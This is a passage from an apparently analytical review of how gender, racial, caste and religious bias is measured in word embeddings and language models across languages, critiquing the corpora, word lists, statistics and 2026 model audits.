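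All seven embeddings linked instruments with good words and weapons with bad ones (d between 1.32 and 1.50), so a failed embedding can't explain the scores near zero. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that parents talking to small children at home mention both parents in connection with both work and home, in sentences like "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon". They suggest that the date explains the film and television scores, since most of the books appeared before 1923 and many of the films and programmes are recent. The newer corpora did have weaker stereotypes overall, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Since the old texts are all books and the new ones all scripts, the comparison can't separate the effect of the period from that of the format.

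Charlesworth and colleagues emphasize the consistency of the results. Averaged over all seven corpora and four tests, d was 0.57, and they found little or no significant variation between corpora. But each score in the table has a standard error of about 0.4, so the study could easily have missed real variation. The largest difference on the home and work test, 1.22 between adults' books and parents' speech, has a rough 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 2.4. Even this interval overstates the evidence for a real difference, because 1.22 is the largest of 21 differences between pairs of corpora. The study is good evidence that English texts contain these stereotypes on average, but it gives little reason to think the stereotypes are equally strong in every corpus.

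When a study compares languages, its texts may differ in kind as much as in language. Dunn, Li and Sastre (2022), in *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures*, note that the largest corpus in many languages is the Bible or other religious writing. They measured the effect of the kind of text in 17 languages, with 100 million words each from Wikipedia, the web and Twitter. For 1,000 common words in each language, they counted how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours in one embedding were also among its ten nearest in another. In Finnish, the web and Twitter embeddings shared 25 percent of these neighbours, the web and Wikipedia 20 percent, and Twitter and Wikipedia 14 percent. They conclude that it is more accurate to speak of an Arabic Wikipedia embedding than of an Arabic embedding.

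Dunn and colleagues could also predict these overlaps before training any models, by comparing how often the most common words or letter sequences occur in each corpus. Corpus similarity and overlap correlated at 0.94 on average. There were only three pairs of corpora per language, so the correlation for a single language is weak evidence, but it was strong in nearly all 17 languages. A researcher can use this check to see how far two corpora of one language differ, but not whether a German corpus and a Turkish one are equally typical of their languages, because similarity scores are not on the same scale across languages.

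### Whether languages keep their rank

If every language scored 0.3 lower on subtitles than on Wikipedia, the choice of corpus wouldn't affect how the languages rank, but it does if some score higher on subtitles and others score lower.

A study of 25 languages measured the association of men with careers and women with family in fastText embeddings of Wikipedia and of film and television subtitles. The average score was the same for both sources (difference 0.00, interval −0.17 to 0.16). But across the 20 languages with both kinds of text, the scores correlated at only 0.51, which means that many languages scored higher or lower on subtitles than on Wikipedia, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

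To see what 0.51 implies, suppose that each language has some true level of the association, T, and that each corpus measures it with its own independent error, e. If the two corpora are equally good measures, then

correlation = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of e)

A correlation of 0.51 therefore means that about half the variance in each set of scores is common to both, and the other half is specific to the corpus. Squaring the correlation gives 0.26, which is the share of the variance in one set that the other can predict. This share is lower because the predicting scores contain errors too.

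The practical consequence is easier to see with pairs of languages. If the scores follow a normal curve, the chance that two randomly chosen languages come in the same order in both corpora is

1/2 + arcsin(0.51) / π ≈ 0.67

A guess would be right half the time. Under the same assumptions, a researcher would need to average about four such corpora per language for T to account for 80 percent of the variance in the averages. These figures are rough, because with 20 languages the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.78.

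The half that belongs to the particular corpus may be partly noise, because the study used only eight words per list and an embedding changes somewhat with each training run. Training on two random halves of the same corpus would show how much is noise. If results from the two halves of each corpus correlated at only 0.60, correcting for noise would raise the correlation between subtitles and Wikipedia from 0.51 to 0.51 / 0.60, or 0.85. The two sources would then agree about most languages, and longer lists or larger samples would help more than new kinds of text.

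The shared half, however, may include more than what people write about men and women. The researchers used the same translated lists for both corpora. If a translator chose an ambiguous word for *office*, that language would get a lower score in both, and the error would look like agreement between the corpora. Grammar would also affect both scores, because a noun has the same gender in a film as in an encyclopedia. Having a different translator prepare the lists for each corpus would remove the problem of shared translation errors, but not the effect of grammar.

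*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (Napp, 2023) examines whether stereotypes are stronger in richer and more individualistic countries, using 82 languages from Wikipedia and 75 from Common Crawl. The raw gender gaps from the two sources correlated at 0.66 for career, 0.49 for mathematics and 0.42 for science, and at 0.59 for all three combined. Napp attributes the imperfect agreement to Wikipedia being more factual and covering a narrower range of writing.

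However, different stereotypes measured in the same source sometimes agreed better than the same stereotype measured in two sources. Within Wikipedia, the mathematics and science scores correlated at 0.75, more strongly than the mathematics scores from Wikipedia and Common Crawl did. Napp takes the agreement between stereotypes as a sign that some corpora are more stereotyped overall. Some of it could instead come from the method, because the tests share their male and female words and a raw gap depends on the scale of the embedding. Within Common Crawl, the mathematics and science scores correlated at only 0.47, so whatever links them is stronger in the Wikipedia embeddings.

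### Portuguese, Esperanto and the role of grammar

The 45-language comparison of gender prejudice includes the four average similarities for every language, so the same language can be compared across the two corpora. The gap below is positive when the male words are closer to positive words than the female words are. Ranks run from the largest gap to the smallest among the 43 languages present in both corpora.

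| Language | Wikipedia gap | Rank | Common Crawl gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.000 | 36 | 0.015 | 15 |
| Esperanto | 0.016 | 8 | 0.007 | 22 |

The Portuguese gap is significant only on Common Crawl and the Esperanto gap only on Wikipedia, even though the words and the algorithm were the same. A researcher with only one of these corpora would therefore find prejudice against women in only one of the two languages. In eight of the 43 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Estonian, the gap changed direction between the corpora.

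Across all 43 languages, the gaps from the two sources correlate at 0.73, a stronger correlation than for career words. One reason may be that this comparison used longer lists, with about a hundred words for each gender. But the correlation is 0.78 among the 27 languages that the researchers classed as gendered and only 0.14 among the 16 that they classed as genderless, a group that includes English. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01). Nine of the gendered languages are Slavic and may resemble one another for that reason, but the correlation among gendered languages is still 0.78 without them.

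Grammar would produce this pattern. In French or Russian, many of the positive and negative words have a fixed gender or appear in a form that shows one, and this moves the score by a similar amount in any French or Russian corpus. Genderless languages lack that constant influence. But they also differ less from one another on Common Crawl, so noise would change their order more easily. Whichever explanation is right, agreement between two corpora is not enough to show that a score reflects what people write about women and men, and the corpora hardly agreed on the languages where grammar could contribute least.

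### Why a bigger corpus might look more biased

Cosine similarity depends on the proportions of different statements in a corpus, not on the size of the corpus. Adding a second copy of the German Wikipedia to the first would double the number of sentences about both male and female engineers, so the bias scores should stay nearly the same. Lauscher and Glavaš called German texts less biased because they expected a bigger corpus to contain more bias, but they confused the number of biased statements with their share of the text.

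Corpus size affects how precisely an embedding places each word. In a small corpus, random errors spread out the scores within each list, and a wider spread lowers d. A small Wikipedia may therefore seem less biased because its embedding is poor. This effect should matter most when words are rare, and differences in content can easily outweigh it. In the seven corpora of Charlesworth and colleagues, the rank correlation between the number of words and the average score is −0.04. The telephone conversations, with 3.1 million words, have the highest average score (1.02), while the adult books, with 40.3 million words, average 0.67.

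How often particular words occur may matter more than the total number of words in the corpus. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing *he* from the English Wikipedia. This cut *he* from about 11.8 million occurrences to one million, then to 100,000 and 10,000, while *she* stayed above three million. The remaining sentences still used *he* in the same kinds of contexts, so a good measure of gender bias should have barely changed.

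Changing how often *he* occurred shifted the gender scores of about 4,400 words in all three algorithms tested. In fastText, words of every frequency scored as more female as *he* became rarer, until every group of words leaned female on average. In word2vec, this happened mainly to common words. In GloVe, common words shifted towards the more common pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*. The same thing happened in comparisons of *african* with *european* and *rich* with *poor*.

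The most extreme version, with *she* over 300 times as common as *he*, is unlikely to occur in any real corpus. The mildest version, with *she* about 3.4 times as common as *he*, is more realistic. It reverses the ratio in the original Wikipedia. Two corpora could differ by that much if one is full of biographies of men and the other is full of romance novels.

As with the shuffled Wikipedia, the WEAT removes part of this distortion by subtracting one target list's scores from the other's. The shift in fastText's scores would cancel because it was roughly equal for all words. GloVe's shift cancels only if the words in the two lists are equally common, which can change with the corpus. For example, *algebra* and *poetry* may be equally common in an encyclopedia but not in film dialogue. The attribute lists have a similar weakness, because rare words have the same weight in a list's average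 as common ones. In the English Wikipedia corpus used by Valentini and colleagues, *hers* occurs only 5,706 times but counts as much as *she*.

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, show how word frequency can create a convincing but false result. They compared 214 metropolitan areas in the United States, all writing in the same language. To keep corpus size constant, they first trained a word2vec model on tweets from all the areas together, then continued training a copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They repeated this five times and averaged the race scores.

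In areas where tweets linked African American names more strongly with unpleasant words, residents also showed more anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The correlation was 0.23 and held after controlling for poverty, education, population and region, but it fell to 0.06 after controlling for how often African American names appeared in the tweets relative to European American ones. Positive words tend to be more common than negative words, so an embedding that groups words by frequency places rare names nearer the negative words. African American names are rarer in areas where few Black people live, and the embedding test had mostly measured this difference in name frequency.

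Areas with more racial resentment in surveys had lower bias scores, an early sign of a problem, because the researchers would have expected the opposite if the test measured prejudice. That correlation also weakened, from −0.19 to −0.05, once they controlled for name frequency. The result for residential segregation is less clear, because its correlation weakened only from −0.19 to −0.12. Controlling for name frequency could also remove a real effect if prejudiced people write less about Black people. Still, anyone who compares languages should count the names in every corpus, because a small minority's names will be rare whatever the majority thinks of that group.

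Frequency doesn't fully explain the English race scores. GloVe may have shown a racial bias in Wikipedia because it tends to group words by frequency. But van Loon and colleagues also used CBOW, which showed no such bias there, so the effect must depend on the texts as well.

### Holding the amount of text constant

Cutting every corpus to the same size removes the most obvious advantage of languages with large corpora, but discards most of their text. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, tested how much this evens out differences between languages. They drew five samples of 100,000 sentences from each of 26 Wikipedias, trained an embedding on each sample and counted how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. In an English example with larger samples, *rock* kept about two thirds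 of its neighbours, such as *punk* and *indie*, but *sedimentary* appeared in only one of the three lists of neighbours.

Among embeddings from equal samples, those for Vietnamese were the most stable and those for Korean the least. Embeddings tended to be less stable for languages that attach many prefixes and suffixes to their words and for languages with grammatical gender, probably because each word has more forms. The evidence for both patterns is weak. The model behind them used 97 grammatical properties to predict stability in 37 languages, and its predictions for a language left out of the fitting were not significantly better than the average of the others (p = 0.06). Dunn and colleagues, who studied 17 languages, did not find lower stability in those with complex word forms. Still, a million Finnish words may contain fewer examples of each form than a million English ones, so it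 is better to match corpora on how often the words on the lists occur than on total size.

How the samples are drawn also matters. Burdick and colleagues found that embeddings looked more stable when the samples shared more sentences. If each sentence can appear in several samples, samples from a small Wikipedia overlap more than samples of the same size from a large one. The embeddings for the language with the small Wikipedia would then seem more reliable than they are. Putting each sentence in only one sample avoids this.

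### Holding the content constant

Parallel corpora, such as the film subtitles that McCurdy and Serbetçi used, also keep the subject matter the same. If two languages still get different scores, the possible causes are the language itself, the translators' habits, the word lists and noise. Translators' habits may be a minor factor. Burdick and colleagues compared several Bible translations in German and in French and found very similar stability within each language, except for a French version that deliberately uses simple, everyday words. However, they did not measure bias, and a translator's choice between *Arzt* and *Ärztin* for the English *doctor* could change a gender score without much effect on stability.

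Using a parallel corpus removes differences that many researchers want to measure. If Turkish newspapers write about women mainly as mothers, a corpus of translated American films won't show it. Bible translations are unlikely to reveal much about attitudes to careers, and both kinds of text carry the stereotypes of the culture that produced the original. Parallel texts are therefore useful for studying grammar but poorly suited to studying speakers.

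The opposite design keeps only texts originally written in the language. Wikipedia editors often translate articles, so part of the French Wikipedia may be translated from English. The researchers who compared 25 languages rebuilt their Wikipedia corpora using only articles originally written in each language. The career scores from these corpora had a correlation of 0.60 with the results of IATs taken in countries where each language is dominant, compared with 0.48 for the full Wikipedias. They suggest that the scores reflect more of a language's own content when they are based on original articles.

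That explanation is sensible and fits the idea that translation makes languages look more alike. But with 25 languages the two correlations have wide intervals, roughly 0.27 to 0.80 and 0.11 to 0.74, so the increase could be chance. Using original articles also reintroduces differences in subject matter. If one Wikipedia has more articles about footballers and another more about novelists, their scores may differ even if editors in both languages describe men and women in the same way. *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023) similarly warns that differences between the training texts of language models can reflect real differences between societies, but that an unusual concentration on certain topics can exaggerate the bias in one language.

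Studying both translated and original texts from the same source would separate these explanations better than studying either alone. A researcher could collect articles that exist as translations in both the German and the Spanish Wikipedia, and a second set of original articles on similar subjects, chosen so that the words on the lists are equally common in both sets. If the measured bias differs between German and Spanish by the same amount in both sets, the cause is probably the grammar or the word lists. If it differs only in the original articles, the cause is more likely to be what German and Spanish editors write.

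## Comparing racial and ethnic bias between languages

Every society has men and women in similar numbers and every language has words for them, but racial and ethnic groups differ from one society to the next, so a test built for one country's groups may have nothing to measure in another. The English race tests compare first names common among European Americans, such as *Brad*, with those common among African Americans, such as *Jamel*. Most of these names are rare in other languages' text, so Lauscher and Glavaš left the race tests out of their translated collection, XWEAT, and Mukherjee and colleagues left them out of theirs, WEATHub. A larger corpus would not solve the problem, because a Turkish article that mentions a *Jamel* is probably about an American.

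When researchers measure ethnic bias outside English, the score depends on which local group and which cue they choose. The cue is the word that indicates a person's group, such as a first name, surname, nationality or group label.

### Names of local minorities

Tests that use first names are the closest to the original test. Wambsganss and colleagues replaced the American names with native and foreign names from an earlier German-language adaptation and tested three German language models. Scores in the table range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that native names are closer to pleasant words.

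| Test | German BERT | German T5 | German GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native and foreign names | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same, second version of the names | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Second version of the names, other pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.67 | −0.38 | 0.74 |
| Flowers and insects, for comparison | −0.22 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

(The paper's text gives average race scores of 1.25 for BERT and 1.75 for GPT-2, which are impossible on this scale.)

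The first two rows are identical for all three models, but one of them may be a copying error. The two tests must use different name lists, because their scores differed after the researchers trained the models further on student writing (0.52 and 0.31 for T5). Changing the pleasant and unpleasant words reversed the T5 result. BERT placed insects closer to the pleasant words than it placed flowers, which casts doubt on its race scores too. Only GPT-2 gave a consistent result and also placed flowers closer to the pleasant words.

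"Foreign" also means something different in each country. One study built name tests for Italian, Swedish and the German used in Switzerland. The Swedish list had popular names from Afghanistan, India and Syria, and the Swiss list had names from Kosovo, North Macedonia and Turkey. The researchers found no data on immigrants' names for Italy, so they took foreign names such as *Kevin*, *Jennifer* and *Thomas* from a baby-name website. Local names were significantly closer to pleasant words in all three tests. But an Italian called Kevin may well have Italian parents, so the Italian test may measure attitudes to a fashion in names. The study's effect sizes can't be compared in any case, because for another test, with eight words in every list, it reports a d of 3.74, well above the maximum of 2.

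Even well-chosen names can mislead if one group's names are rarer, as van Loon and colleagues found with American tweets.

### Nationality words and group labels

Nationalities are easier to translate than names. Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, used the same thirty nationalities in six languages. They gave BERT models sentences such as "A person from ___ is an enemy" and recorded each country's probability of filling the gap. They divided this probability by the country's probability when *enemy* was also hidden, which corrects for countries that writers mention often in any context. Their score is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio across countries, averaged over ten sentence patterns and seventy social positions, such as professor and refugee.

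If adding *enemy* makes one country three times as likely, leaves a second unchanged and makes a third one-third as likely, the natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.10, 0 and −1.10. Their variance is 0.80, which is about the English model's score.

| Score | English | German | Turkish | Spanish | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model for one language | 0.81 | 5.84 | 8.36 | 12.37 | 15.29 | 65.41 |
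| Multilingual BERT | 0.66 | 0.89 | 10.63 | 0.98 | 392.89 | 208.28 |

The Chinese model's bias score is eighty times the English model's. Its score, a variance of 65, means that the typical country's probability changes by a factor of about 3,000 when the social position appears. For Korean in multilingual BERT, the factor is about 400 million. Prejudice is unlikely to explain numbers this large. When a model splits a country's name into pieces, Ahn and Oh multiply the probabilities of the pieces, so the probabilities of names with more pieces can vary far more. The Chinese BERT model splits text into single characters, so every country's name has at least two pieces. The score may therefore depend more on how a model splits words than on what it has learned about foreigners.

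The scores also depend on which countries are on the list. After some further training of the models, the Spanish score was 10.6 and the Korean score 7.0. Adding five countries to the list raised the Spanish score to 33.2 but the Korean score only to 7.9.

The ranking of countries within each language is more informative than the totals. For *enemy*, the Korean model ranked Japan first, with 31 percent of the scaled probability, while the Turkish model ranked China first and the Chinese model ranked Turkey first. Ahn and Oh connect the Korean result with Japan's occupation of Korea, and the high rank of Iraq in English and German with recent hostility. This is plausible for Japan, but hostility towards Iraq doesn't explain why America ranked first in both English and German. For *pirates*, Somalia ranked first in English, German and Korean, presumably because all three models were trained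 on similar news. Comparing rankings can show which associations languages share, even though it doesn't show which language is more biased.

The list of nationalities is the same in every language, even though China, for example, is a foreign country to most people who write in Turkish and home to most who write in Chinese. The list also leaves out minorities within a country. Ahn and Oh chose nationalities because smaller groups, such as the Navajo, are mentioned too rarely in most languages' text.

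Group labels can name those minorities directly. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) tested programs that rate a text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The researchers trained the same kinds of model on the same number of product reviews in each language. They then changed only the person in a sentence such as "The conversation with him was irritating", so any difference in the rating must come from the change of person. English models tended to be less biased than those for the other languages.

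Comparing bias scores between languages is reasonable for gender, because the test sentences in every language contrast words such as *he* and *she*. The tests for ethnicity differ in nearly every respect. The German test compares a label such as "the Turk" with a plain "him", so part of the effect may come from mentioning any ethnicity at all. The Spanish test compares first names typical of migrants with other first names. The Japanese test uses labels for racial minorities, and Chinese has no ethnic test because the researchers found no suitable source of terms. According to *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), the German labels came from government and charity reports on immigrant groups that are targets of hate. Labels chosen that way should show more bias than labels for typical immigrants. The lower English scores therefore provide little evidence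 that ethnic prejudice is weaker in English text.

Measured bias can vary within one language depending on how the prompt identifies the groups. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that all seven language models tested link Straattaal, an urban street variety of Dutch, with the names of people with a migration background. The effect was among the strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and minimal in Qwen3-30B. Scores rose when the prompt also named the ethnic groups and language varieties, and those of the larger models came close to the maximum of 1. If the test used names in one language and labels in another, this difference would look like a difference between the languages.

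### Caste and religion in Indian languages

In India, a surname often reveals a person's caste (an inherited social rank) and sometimes their religion. Malik, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations*, used this to build bias tests for Hindi. They drew lower-caste names from a government list and left out ambiguous ones, such as *kumhar*, which is both a caste name and the word for a potter. They ran each test with positive and negative words translated from the English lists, and again with words that are common in Hindi.

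| Groups compared, Hindi GloVe (d) | Translated words | Hindi words |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-caste and lower-caste names | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Hindu and Muslim religious terms | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| Hindu and Muslim surnames | 0.93 | 1.55 |
| Urban and rural occupations | −0.08 | 1.58 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that translated lists miss much of the bias. Their best evidence is the occupation test, in which the translated words detected no bias. But they chose the local words partly from research on discrimination in India, so those words may fit Indian stereotypes more closely than the English words fit American ones. The local tests are good evidence that caste and religious stereotypes exist in Hindi text, but a Hindi score of 1.5 and an English race score of 1.4 don't show that the two biases are similar in size. The scores also depend on the algorithm. When the researchers put the same words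 into simple sentences, the caste score was 1.40 with GloVe and 0.48 with ELMo, a language model.

Mukherjee and colleagues extended these tests to English, Bengali, Telugu, Marathi, Punjabi and Urdu, and ran them on a multilingual BERT model. In Hindi, both religion tests were significant, with a d of 0.97 for religious terms and 1.41 for surnames. In Bengali, the test with religious terms was significantly reversed (−1.18), with the Muslim terms closer to the positive words. The caste test was reversed in Punjabi (−1.22) and Urdu (−1.11). None of the Indian tests was significant in English, Telugu or Marathi.

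One possible reason for the Bengali result is that much Bengali text comes from Bangladesh, where Muslims, the minority in the Hindi test, are the majority. Similarly, Urdu is the national language of Pakistan, where Hindu caste names are likely to be rare and to carry different associations. Nobody has tested these explanations, and some of the results may be due to chance. If Mukherjee and colleagues ran all thirteen Hindi tests in seven languages, we would expect about nine significant results by chance, counting both directions. They list eight, five of which pass a stricter threshold at which we would expect about two by chance. A few are therefore probably real, but we can't tell which.

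The words for a group can also differ between two languages of the same region. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences about groups in Goa, a state in western India, in English and Konkani. A score of 50 percent means that a model prefers the stereotyped sentence as often as the alternative. In English, the caste scores of five models ranged from 53.5 to 67.3 percent. In Konkani, three models trained for Indian languages scored 51.5, 43.6 and 44.6 percent. The paper suggests that Konkani speakers use their own terms for castes, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, which the models have seldom seen. The other two models could barely tell Konkani sentences from nonsense, so a score near 50 percent from them does not show that they are fair.

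Even when the language is English, a test designed for American racial groups can miss bias against local groups. *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (2022), for example, found that a widely used English program rated sentences more negatively when they mentioned Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order, or Muslims.

### Two audits from 2026

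*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* compared gender and racial bias in the same eleven models, which came from American, Chinese and European companies. The models rated the urgency of emergency calls from 1 to 5. Each of fifteen scenarios had two versions that differed only in the description of one person. The researchers ran every version thirty times per model in both English and Mandarin, producing 19,800 answers. They measured bias as the average change in urgency between the two versions, ignoring its direction.

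| Average change in urgency | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religion (Muslim dress or name, or no mention) | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender (woman or man) | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race ("Black man", or no mention) | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

These changes were small on average, about a tenth of a level for race in English, and were concentrated in ambiguous calls. When a caller described a stabbing or an assault in progress, the models gave nearly the same answer regardless of who was involved.

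Because the score ignores direction, it doesn't show whether a model treats Black suspects as more dangerous. When a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the urgency by 0.22 in English and 0.11 in Mandarin. When the caller reported a drunk and aggressive man outside a bar, the same description raised it by 0.12 in English and 0.06 in Mandarin. Neither Mandarin change was significant, and the other three race scenarios showed no clear effect in either language. The higher English race score depends on few scenarios, including some where the models may have overcorrected. The researchers suggest that safety training has made models cautious about race, which could also make the race scores smaller than those for religion.

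The cue also means something different in the Mandarin calls, which the translator moved to Chinese streets while keeping the "Black man". In an American city he belongs to a large local minority, while in a Chinese city he is probably a foreigner. The lower Mandarin score shows that the models react less to this description in Mandarin, but it doesn't show how they would treat a Uyghur or Tibetan suspect.

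In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) took the opposite approach, using local texts but the same groups in every language. Sun collected 12,000 Reddit posts written locally in English, Spanish, French and German, a thousand for each kind of bias in each language, and translated only the search terms. Three native speakers had to agree that a post contained a stereotype. Six older models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, then chose ten times between the stereotyped version of a post and one that swapped women and men, Black and white people, or Muslims and Christians.

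The score measures how far the ten choices are from an even split:

score = 2 × |number of stereotyped choices − 5| / 10

A model that chooses the stereotype seven times out of ten scores 0.4, and so does a model that chooses it three times out of ten. A model that never chooses the stereotype gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a model that always chooses it.

| Average of six models | English | French | Spanish | German |
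|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.310 | 0.285 |
| Race | 0.245 | 0.285 | 0.305 | 0.323 |
| Religion | 0.257 | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.350 |

In all six models, German has the highest scores for race and religion, and Spanish has the highest for gender. But all the models were given the same posts, so this pattern could still be due to which posts were collected. The scores are also low. Sun points out that a model answering at random would average 0.246, which is about the English score. The three commercial models mostly scored even lower, which means their answers were split more evenly than random answers would be. One possible reason is that the order of the two options alternated. A model that always picked the first option would choose each version five times and score 0 whatever the post said, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a model is fair.

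Differences within a language were as large as some differences between languages. Averaged over the three kinds of bias, Australian posts scored 0.279 and Canadian posts 0.220, a gap of 0.059, compared with 0.034 between French and English. A different mix of Australian and Canadian posts would therefore have changed the gap between English and French considerably.

### What happens to a ranking

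In both audits, the languages rank differently for different biases, so an overall ranking depends on which biases the researcher includes. In the dispatch audit, the average of gender and race is 0.094 in English and 0.105 in Mandarin, so Mandarin appears more biased. Adding religion raises the averages to 0.133 and 0.128, which reverses the order. In the Reddit audit, Spanish and German have almost the same overall average, 0.315 and 0.319, because the higher Spanish gender score nearly offsets the higher German scores for race and religion. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* found a similar unevenness between English and Swahili, with the share of stereotyped answers changing by as much as 12 percentage points for some of the nine kinds of bias.

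It is safer to name the bias in every comparison. The dispatch audit can support the claim that the models reacted more to a caller's description of a Black man in English than in Mandarin, but claiming that English is more racist than Mandarin would require some way of comparing prejudice against different groups.

### Whether different groups can share one scale

A common test has the advantage of keeping the group fixed across languages. If every language's test concerns Black and white people and uses the same cue, scores can't differ because one researcher chose a more despised minority than another. A company that offers one model in many languages also has a practical reason to ask whether Black or Muslim users get worse answers in some of those languages.

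The argument for local tests is that a common test can miss the prejudice that does the most harm in a society. The American lists leave out caste, and a German-language test of bias against Black people would miss hostility towards Turks. A low score on a common test may only mean that people writing in the language tested write little about the group.

Neither kind of test provides a common unit. A group's distance from the positive words depends on the embedding, the words and the cue, so equal distances for Dalits in Hindi and Turks in German would not establish that the bias against them is equal. Malik and colleagues provide a partial basis for comparison, because they also measured how well the Hindi embedding links places such as mosques and temples with the right religion. That test gave a d of 1.75, compared with 1.28 for the positive and negative words. For lists of equal length,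 these values mean that the prejudice test separates its lists slightly less than half as far as the factual test does, relative to the spread within each list. A researcher could calculate the same proportion in other languages, but it has the same weakness as dividing by the flower and insect score.

A better compromise is to use the same rule for choosing groups in every country, rather than the same groups. For example, researchers could take the three largest ethnic minorities in each country's census and represent them all by first names. They could match those names with majority names that are equally common in the corpus, and have local speakers confirm which group each name suggests. In every country, the scores would then measure how texts portray the largest minorities. Also running a test with the same groups in every language would show whether the order of the languages depends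 on the choice of groups.

Such a rule has to apply to countries, because languages like Spanish and English are spoken in several countries with different minorities. The largest minorities in Mexico and Spain are different groups, so Spanish would need at least two lists and two corpora, and might get two different places in the ranking.

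## Testing whether differences between languages reflect their speakers' societies

Two languages may get different bias scores because their speakers think or live differently. Text that links women with family may come from people who believe that women belong at home, or from people describing a society in which women do most of the childcare. Testing the first explanation requires evidence about beliefs, such as surveys or the IAT, while testing the second requires statistics on who does which job.

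Both ideas predict that where text contains a stronger association, some measure that doesn't use text will also be higher. The match should be specific, so that text about careers predicts beliefs about careers better than it predicts other beliefs. The match should also appear among people in different countries who write in the same language, because translation and grammar can't produce it there.

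### Twenty-five languages and the IAT

The researchers who compared 25 languages looked for such a match using results on the career version of the IAT from 657,335 people in 39 countries, who visited the Project Implicit website between 2005 and 2016. About 546,000 of them were in the United States, while the median country had 1,145 participants. The researchers adjusted each score for the person's age and gender and for the order of the two blocks, then averaged the scores for the countries where each language is dominant.

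For the text measure, native speakers translated eight career words, eight family words and eight words each for men and women. If a career or family word had two gendered forms, the researchers compared only words of the same gender, so shared endings favoured neither men nor women. In Spanish, for example, they compared *hombre* ("man") with *niños* (male children) and *mujer* ("woman") with *niñas* (female children).

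The table shows how the text scores correlated with the IAT, with participants' ratings of how male or female they considered career and family, and with the percentage of women among science and technology graduates. An asterisk marks a correlation that is not significant at the 5 percent level.

| Text | IAT | Participants' own ratings | Women among science graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles, 20 languages | 0.50 | −0.08* | −0.55 |
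| Wikipedia, 25 languages | 0.48 | 0.34* | −0.19* |
| Wikipedia, original articles only | 0.60 | – | – |

The match with the IAT appears in every kind of text, which is the best evidence so far that the scores reflect something about speakers. But the match is loose, since a correlation of 0.48 leaves about three quarters of the variation between languages unexplained.

The differences between countries are also very small. The adjusted country averages have a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with about 0.35 for individuals. Women in the sample scored 0.41 and men 0.32, a gap three times the standard deviation between countries. Slight differences in who visits the website could therefore change a country's position. The researchers adjusted for age and gender, but not for education or knowledge of English.

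Knowledge of English matters because everyone took the test in English. The researchers consider this a conservative choice, since a test in people's own languages should reveal the associations in those languages more clearly. But it could have strengthened the correlation. Fluent readers probably react to the meaning of English words more automatically, which might raise their IAT scores. Text in the languages of richer countries also had stronger career stereotypes (the correlation with income was 0.58 for subtitles and 0.64 for Wikipedia), so if fluent readers are more common in those countries, fluency could produce part of the correlation between IAT scores and text. Repeating the IAT in each country's own language would test this.

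The age of a country's population is another possible influence. IAT scores were higher in countries with older populations, even after adjustment for participants' own ages. Holding median age constant, using the published correlations, lowers the correlation between text and IAT scores to about 0.43 for Wikipedia and 0.41 for subtitles. Text still predicted IAT scores when the researchers controlled for both income and median age, so neither fully accounts for the match.

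### Why the match is with the IAT and not with stated beliefs

The text scores did not reliably predict participants' own ratings. One possible reason is that the embeddings and the IAT both measure quick associations between words, while a rating also reflects what people are willing to endorse. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) support this view in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*. They combined representations learned from text with people's ratings of words, and this combination predicted implicit attitudes better than explicit attitudes did. Alternatively, the ratings may have been too crude, because participants rated career and family on a scale from 1 to 7, and people in different countries may mean different things by a 5.

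A match between text and people can also be misleading if it compares topics instead of societies. *Echoes of Culture* compared the attitudes of about 100,000 English-speaking Americans towards 55 topics, such as dogs and cats or love and money, with text in English and 53 other languages. The attitudes also matched the text in some of the other languages. The participants did not speak those languages, so the match must come from preferences that many societies share. To show that text reflects a particular society, a study has to find that differences in text match differences between people.

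The study of 25 languages included such a test on British and American English. The researchers trained embeddings on equally large samples of British and American text and used 31 IATs, on subjects from careers to food choices such as protein and carbohydrates. Associations that were stronger in American text than in British text also tended to be stronger among American participants than among British ones, and vice versa.

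This result is valuable because the two groups share a language and the test covers many topics. However, only 1,522 of the 27,045 results were British, about 49 per IAT. Across the 31 IATs, the difference in text and the difference in people correlated at 0.30, with a rough 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.59. A model based on individual results did find a significant match. It was not exactly the preregistered analysis, but the researchers report that the two agreed.

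### Stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries

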